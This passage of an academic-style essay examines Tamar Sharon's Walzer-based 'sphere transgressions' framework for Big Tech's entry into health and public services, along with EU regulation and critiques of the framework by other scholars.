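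Besides opening up operating systems, the Digital Markets Act restricts what gatekeepers may do with data. They may not use people's personal data across their different services without consent, and they may not use AI to draw inferences from their business customers' non-public data, even with the customers' consent (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023). These rules make it harder for a company to carry an advantage from one service to another, a restriction Walzer would recognise as a blocked exchange. They partly address dependence, but they do not give a hospital a share in the value of a model. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) describes the act as "a backdoor AI governance tool". Because the act reaches AI through competition law, it still has the focus on markets that Sharon and Gellert criticised.

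The AI Act has a different purpose. Its rules on training data are an attempt to encourage high-performing AI, according to Oxford Law Blogs. Better data may make a hospital's diagnostic tool more reliable, but it doesn't affect who profits from the tool or whether the hospital could manage without it.

The concern about paying twice applies most to the European Health Data Space, because it will open Europeans' health records to researchers and companies across the EU. Its stated aims include helping companies develop AI tools for medical decisions. Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025) found nothing in the regulation about how the value of those tools would return to European hospitals or citizens. They suggest that governments could charge companies for access, negotiate lower prices for the finished products or attach other conditions.

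### Why add public health ethics

Kraaijeveld and Sharon think medical ethics has a blind spot similar to the one in data protection law. The boards that approve medical research mostly ask whether it might harm individual participants and whether they have given informed consent. A study can meet both requirements and still draw money away from a more urgent disease or tie a health service to one supplier. No single participant suffers these harms, so nobody's consent would settle the matter.

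Public health ethics considers effects on the whole population. For example, a virtual assistant for people with diabetes may help most of its users, but people who struggle with reading or technology may benefit less. A study of its users could find a clear benefit even as the gap between those users and everyone else widened.

The field has also long debated when a government may interfere for the sake of health, most familiarly in arguments over vaccination. Kraaijeveld and Sharon borrow John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others. They argue that when a company's activities pose an unacceptable risk to public health, the government has an initial reason to intervene, which it must weigh against the benefits to patients. Mill was concerned with the liberty of individuals, and a corporation's claim to be left alone is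 presumably weaker, so regulating Apple should be easier to justify than compulsory vaccination.

The harm principle gives Sharon's theory a way to judge how serious a transgression is and whether the state should act, which it previously lacked. But the principle can conflict with Walzer's rule. If a company takes over part of a health service and runs it well, its new power is illegitimate under Walzer's rule, yet the harm principle offers little reason to stop it until somebody gets hurt. Kraaijeveld and Sharon partly avoid the conflict by arguing that dependence is itself a danger, because a company could later change its terms or lose interest. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to intervene before patients suffer, although it would be acting on a prediction about the company's behaviour.

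## How other scholars have extended, amended and questioned the framework

Most published discussion of Sharon's framework comes from scholars close to her. In 2024 the journal *Information, Communication & Society* devoted a special issue to sphere transgressions, with eight articles, a commentary and the editorial in which Stevens and colleagues set out the theory. Nearly all the contributors had attended workshops at Radboud in June or November 2022, and members of Sharon's project wrote or co-wrote three of the articles. No outsider appears to have published a full critique. The closest is a 2024 conference paper by Eva Iris Otto, a researcher in Copenhagen.

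The contributors still raise real difficulties, and the editorial concedes some of them. But people who attend a workshop on a framework mostly want to improve it, so the number of articles using Sharon's idea is weak evidence of how a hostile reader would judge it.

### A digital sphere or a digital layer

Stevens and colleagues themselves raise the most basic objection to the idea of a digital sphere. Software now runs through medicine, education and politics, so the digital may be less like a separate sphere than an "overlay (or underlay)" that cuts across them all. They leave the question open but defend the idea for its "heuristic value", because it helps researchers notice risks whether or not such a sphere really exists. Sharon acknowledged in 2020 that Walzer never named a digital sphere. According to the University of Amsterdam, she has also described spheres in general as abstract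 and somewhat heuristic.

A heuristic is enough for deciding what to investigate, but an accusation of injustice needs a stronger basis. Walzer's own rule may provide one, although Stevens and colleagues do not make this argument. To judge whether someone received x merely because they hold y, we have to know what x means, but y does not need its own sphere. Under the rule, it is unjust for Apple to get a say in epidemic policy merely because it controls the iPhone, whichever sphere, if any, that control belongs to.

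Sharon could therefore give up the idea of a digital sphere and keep her main criticism. She would find it harder to defend the claim that the companies' advantage was initially fair, because that claim depends on a sphere where goods are distributed by merit. Apple sells phones, and in Walzer's scheme commodities change hands through free exchange, whether or not the seller deserves the sale. A critic could place the phones in the market sphere and the engineers' knowledge in the sphere of education. Sharon's account would then look much more like the familiar one, in which success in the market gives companies power in other spheres.

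The editorial's reply, that many people see the companies' success as mainly earned, doesn't remove this problem. In Walzer's theory, a shared understanding can settle which principle governs a good, but whether a particular firm satisfied that principle is a question of fact. A candidate who failed an exam has not earned the post, even if everyone believes she passed.

Part of the editorial's argument fits the picture of a layer better. Stevens and colleagues hold that technology brings a logic of efficiency, standardization and control, which can corrode goods such as education and care. A hospital that digitalizes takes on that logic no matter who wrote the software.

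### When law enters a technology company

The legal scholar Pietro Ortolani asks whether movement between spheres can also do good. As Stevens and colleagues summarise his article, technology companies have entered the sphere of law through online platforms for resolving disputes. Legal expertise and values have also entered technology companies, which Ortolani calls "counter-transgression". His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which includes law professors and former judges and reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove.

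Lawyers train to weigh one person's freedom of speech against harm to another, so their skill is relevant to the board's work. If they have influence there because of that skill, Walzer's rule suggests more simply that they haven't transgressed. The case then gives no reason to believe in good transgressions.

The board is also an imperfect parallel to the contact-tracing interface, because Facebook created the board, funds it through a trust and decided its powers. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on policy. Apple set terms that France could not change, whereas the lawyers work on terms that Facebook wrote. A closer parallel would be a legislature imposing legal standards on Facebook against its will, which most people would call regulation.

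Ortolani's question exposes an ambiguity in the word "transgression". Sharon's team has said that transgressions may be beneficial, and Kraaijeveld and Sharon say the same of Big Tech's influence on health. This is obviously true if a transgression is just a company's entry into a new sphere. If it is an illegitimate conversion, as Sharon's charge of injustice requires, it remains illegitimate even when it brings benefits. For example, a patient may recover thanks to a device whose maker had no right to decide which diseases scientists should study.

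A company's entry into a sphere is also hard to define. Sharon argued in 2021 that partnerships between companies and medical researchers span several spheres at once. A clinical study on an iPhone involves medicine, science and commerce from the start, so nobody can identify the moment when the company entered medicine. An investigator can instead ask whose reasons prevail when the partners disagree.

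### Researchers who "make do"

In *Sphere transgressions in medical research* (2024), Marthe Stevens, a member of Sharon's team, warns that the framework risks a "simplistic one-directional understanding" of Big Tech colonizing the field. She interviewed medical researchers in the Netherlands and the United States who used Apple's ResearchKit, and found that they were "making do", using a variety of tactics to deal with what Apple offered rather than simply welcoming or resisting it.

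Stevens takes these terms from the French historian Michel de Certeau, who distinguished the strategies of institutions, which control a place of their own, from the tactics of people who must operate in a place someone else controls. For example, a tenant uses a tactic when she furnishes a rented flat to suit herself, making it more her own without changing who owns it. Stevens thinks that studying researchers' tactics helps identify what they need and care about, and that this knowledge could strengthen medical research.

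Her interviews correct the picture of scientists as passive recipients. They are weaker evidence about how much power Apple has, partly because interviews with people who use ResearchKit don't show how many others turned it down. Scientists can also use tactics while still depending on Apple, as de Certeau's distinction implies. A scientist who finds a way around a limit in Apple's software still needs Apple to keep supplying the software.

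Social scientists who work inside such projects might learn more about that dependence. Wehrens, Wallenburg and Oldenhof, also writing in the special issue, discuss researchers who join consortia that develop healthcare technology. They argue that the framework creates new opportunities and new difficulties for studying transgressions as they happen. An observer at the meetings could see whether a hospital tried to change a company's terms and what happened next, which press releases seldom reveal, but would depend on the consortium for access.

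Otto did this kind of close observation in Denmark, and it led her to doubt the framework itself. She spent 12 months doing fieldwork with a company that makes mobile apps, and also mapped the country's wider app market. Such companies build much of the digital infrastructure of Danish public services. Otto argues that public and private actors redraw the boundaries between spheres to suit the situation, which lets them connect spheres that can seem irreconcilable. She proposes replacing the term "value spheres" with "value condensations", which suggests values gathering around a particular piece of work.

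Sharon can accept that boundaries move, because she already holds that people must redraw them as new kinds of advantage appear. Who redraws them matters more, and Walzer expected the members of a society to do so according to their shared understandings. If a ministry and its supplier can move a boundary whenever a contract requires it, there is no settled boundary to transgress. Otto's case may not extend to Apple, since a public body can presumably replace a local app developer more easily than it can do without the iPhone. But that is a difference in bargaining power, which a critic of market power would have noticed without a theory of spheres.

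### Palantir and the habits of security work

Sharon's standard case is a consumer technology company that became very good at making digital products, but Palantir made its name in security. During the pandemic it supplied health authorities with software for monitoring the spread of Covid-19. A year earlier, in 2019, human rights organisations had severely criticised its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that arrests and deports migrants.

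Marjolein Lanzing, another member of Sharon's team, examines this move in *Traveling technology and perverted logics* (2024). She argues that critics of Palantir too often confine themselves to data protection. She expects Palantir to bring the dangers Sharon associates with Big Tech in general, such as new dependencies and too little return to the public, and adds another that she thinks may make the company "particularly pernicious". In her view, exclusionary politics perverted the logic of the security sphere in which Palantir worked, so health services should be especially careful about importing its technology.

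Palantir's role in British health care outlasted the pandemic emergency. According to Kraaijeveld and Sharon, Palantir helped the NHS track hospital beds, oxygen capacity and ventilators during the pandemic. In November 2023, NHS England announced that a group led by Palantir had won a seven-year, £330 million contract for a platform to connect data across the English health service.

Lanzing's argument changes the theory by adding a third sphere. In the standard version, the company brings expertise from the digital sphere. Palantir may also bring habits from immigration enforcement, which sorts people in order to exclude some of them, while a health service should sort them by need. This worry would remain even if Palantir had won every contract on merit.

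But a company's history is only indirect evidence about its products. Software that counts ventilators doesn't exclude anyone merely because its maker also worked for an immigration agency. Showing that the logic of security had entered health care would require evidence from the hospital, such as how the software ranks patients or who can see their records. Lanzing concludes only that the history warrants "special vigilance", which the evidence supports. Her argument might also apply if the software itself were unaffected but migrants avoided hospitals that used it because they knew of Palantir's other work.

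López Solano and Castañeda apply the framework to another security company, the French firm IDEMIA, which developed the privatized infrastructure that Colombia's civil registry uses to identify and authenticate people. Walzer regarded membership of a political community as the first good that people distribute to one another, and a civil registry records who is a member. The case is therefore closer to the centre of his theory than a learning app is, although IDEMIA is not one of the Big Tech companies Sharon had in mind.

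### Sectors instead of spheres

Linnet Taylor and her colleagues in the Global Data Justice project took up Sharon's idea but speak of "sector transgressions". In *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* (2022), which the European Artificial Intelligence Fund commissioned, they use the term when companies enter a field where their business models, practices and ethics do not match those of the people already established there. They document such moves during the pandemic in health, education, security, transport, payments and identity services.

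Their definition requires different evidence. An investigator who follows Sharon has to establish how a company won its advantage and what principle governs the sphere it has entered, while one who follows Taylor compares the working methods of the newcomer and the established actors. These methods are easier to observe, particularly in a field such as payments, where it's difficult to say what the good means or who ought to receive it.

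A drawback is that the definition seems to favour incumbents. Established banks may have business models that deserve disruption, and a mismatch between a bank and a newcomer does not show which of them is at fault. Walzer's rule applies to insiders too. A doctor who lets a minister jump the queue breaks it, even if she has worked in the hospital for 30 years.

In *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?* (2023), their commentary for the special issue, Taylor and her co-authors define the problem as "infrastructural power with features of regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when public authorities come to serve the companies they should be supervising. This definition replaces Sharon's emphasis on expertise with an emphasis on infrastructure, so it suits the contact-tracing case, in which control of the operating systems mattered more than skill.

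The commentary also explains why civil society groups find sphere transgressions so hard to resist. Companies can use privacy and data protection for their own ends, much as Sharon argued about Apple and Google. Governments wanted cheap and efficient infrastructure and became more willing to depend on companies to get it. During the pandemic, EU governments also loosened their controls on private companies that provide public services, which made many transgressions legal.

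This last point makes the remedies in the 2022 report harder to apply. Taylor and her colleagues advise campaigners to use "naming, blaming and claiming", which means identifying a transgression, establishing who is responsible, and then seeking redress through strategic litigation, documentation and public campaigns. Litigation works best against a company that has broken a rule. If a government has relaxed the rule, campaigners have to rely more on publicity or find a higher law that the government has violated.

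The group has since extended the idea well beyond Europe. In *Transgressive Tech* (2026), Sabbah, de Souza and colleagues brought together essays by authors from four continents. Their cases include border management in Greece, payments in India and the displacement of Colombia's public health surveillance system by Covid apps. In the opening chapter, Taylor, Martin and colleagues call for a rights-based approach because data protection, competition law and administrative rules have proved inadequate. Sharon and her co-authors want to protect the spheres themselves, including their values and expertise. Rights have a practical advantage because they belong to somebody. A patient who loses access to care can go to court, but it is unclear who could sue on behalf of medicine.

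In the book's second chapter, Vidushi Marda questions the idea of a transgression. She argues that we should pay less attention to when companies enter a sector and more to how they create public-sector demand by inventing new spaces around essential services that only technology can fill. She finds that in several South and South-East Asian countries, the concentration of power seen in the pandemic followed from earlier structural shifts.

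Marda's point complicates Sharon's account as well as Taylor's, because a transgression requires an existing boundary. If a company persuades a ministry that it needs a service nobody has provided before, there may be no established experts to displace and no shared view of who should receive it. Stevens and colleagues trace much of the demand for digital solutions to the institutions themselves and to policymakers. If companies helped to create that demand, a hospital's invitation is weaker evidence that its staff wanted the technology they received.

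### What the members of a sphere still share

The oldest objection to Walzer's theory also applies to Sharon's. Dworkin complained that people do not share the meanings from which Walzer derives his principles. Trappenburg (2025), in *Defending the Medical Sphere*, offers some evidence from medicine, though she writes about Walzer rather than Sharon, and about the spread of markets from the 1980s to the early 2000s rather than Big Tech. She argues that *Spheres of Justice* was highly valuable in those years for preserving shared understandings, and that the principle of medical care according to need survived. Professional norms survived less well, and doctors lost, for instance, the rule they had once accepted that they should not advertise.

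The principle of need has survived, which helps Sharon because it suggests that at least one shared meaning can withstand decades of commercial pressure. The loss of the advertising rule is more difficult for her position. Trappenburg concludes that spheres involve more than distribution, and much of what Sharon fears concerns those other aspects. Walzer's rule about who gets what would provide little basis for objecting if a hospital continued to treat the sickest patients first while a company's software changed what its doctors record, how long they talk to patients and whose judgement they trust.

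Stevens and colleagues go beyond distribution by asking that each sphere's values, forms of expertise and "unique ends" be protected. They then need a way to tell which professional norms deserve protection. A ban on advertising, for example, shields patients from sales pressure but also shields established doctors from competitors. Walzer argued from the meaning of medicine that care should be distributed according to need. Sharon would need a similar argument for each norm she wanted to defend, or she would risk protecting whatever the profession happened to be doing when the company arrived.

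Trappenburg also argues for keeping spheres apart so that no single office sees and decides everything, a reason people can accept even if they disagree about what health care is for. Policymakers increasingly want civil servants to offer each citizen tailor-made help, unhindered by the boundaries between spheres. She is wary of this because an agency that deals with only one part of a citizen's life has less opportunity to abuse its power. For example, a housing officer who knows nothing of a tenant's psychiatric history cannot hold it against him.

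That reason applies to governments as much as to companies. In the special issue, Oldenhof, Kersing and van Zoonen describe an "institutional void" in digital welfare states, where existing legal, ethical and quality procedures cannot deal with the problems digital systems create. They use two case studies to show how sphere transgressions make citizens more vulnerable in this void, and urge authorities to heed "soft signals" of trouble.

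Medicine is probably the easiest case for an argument from shared meanings, since nearly everybody wants sick people to get treatment. Sharon's team also tracks companies in farming, finance and the news, where people much less obviously agree on who should get what. In those fields, Trappenburg's argument about concentrated power may be a safer basis for objecting to a company than Walzer's argument about meaning.
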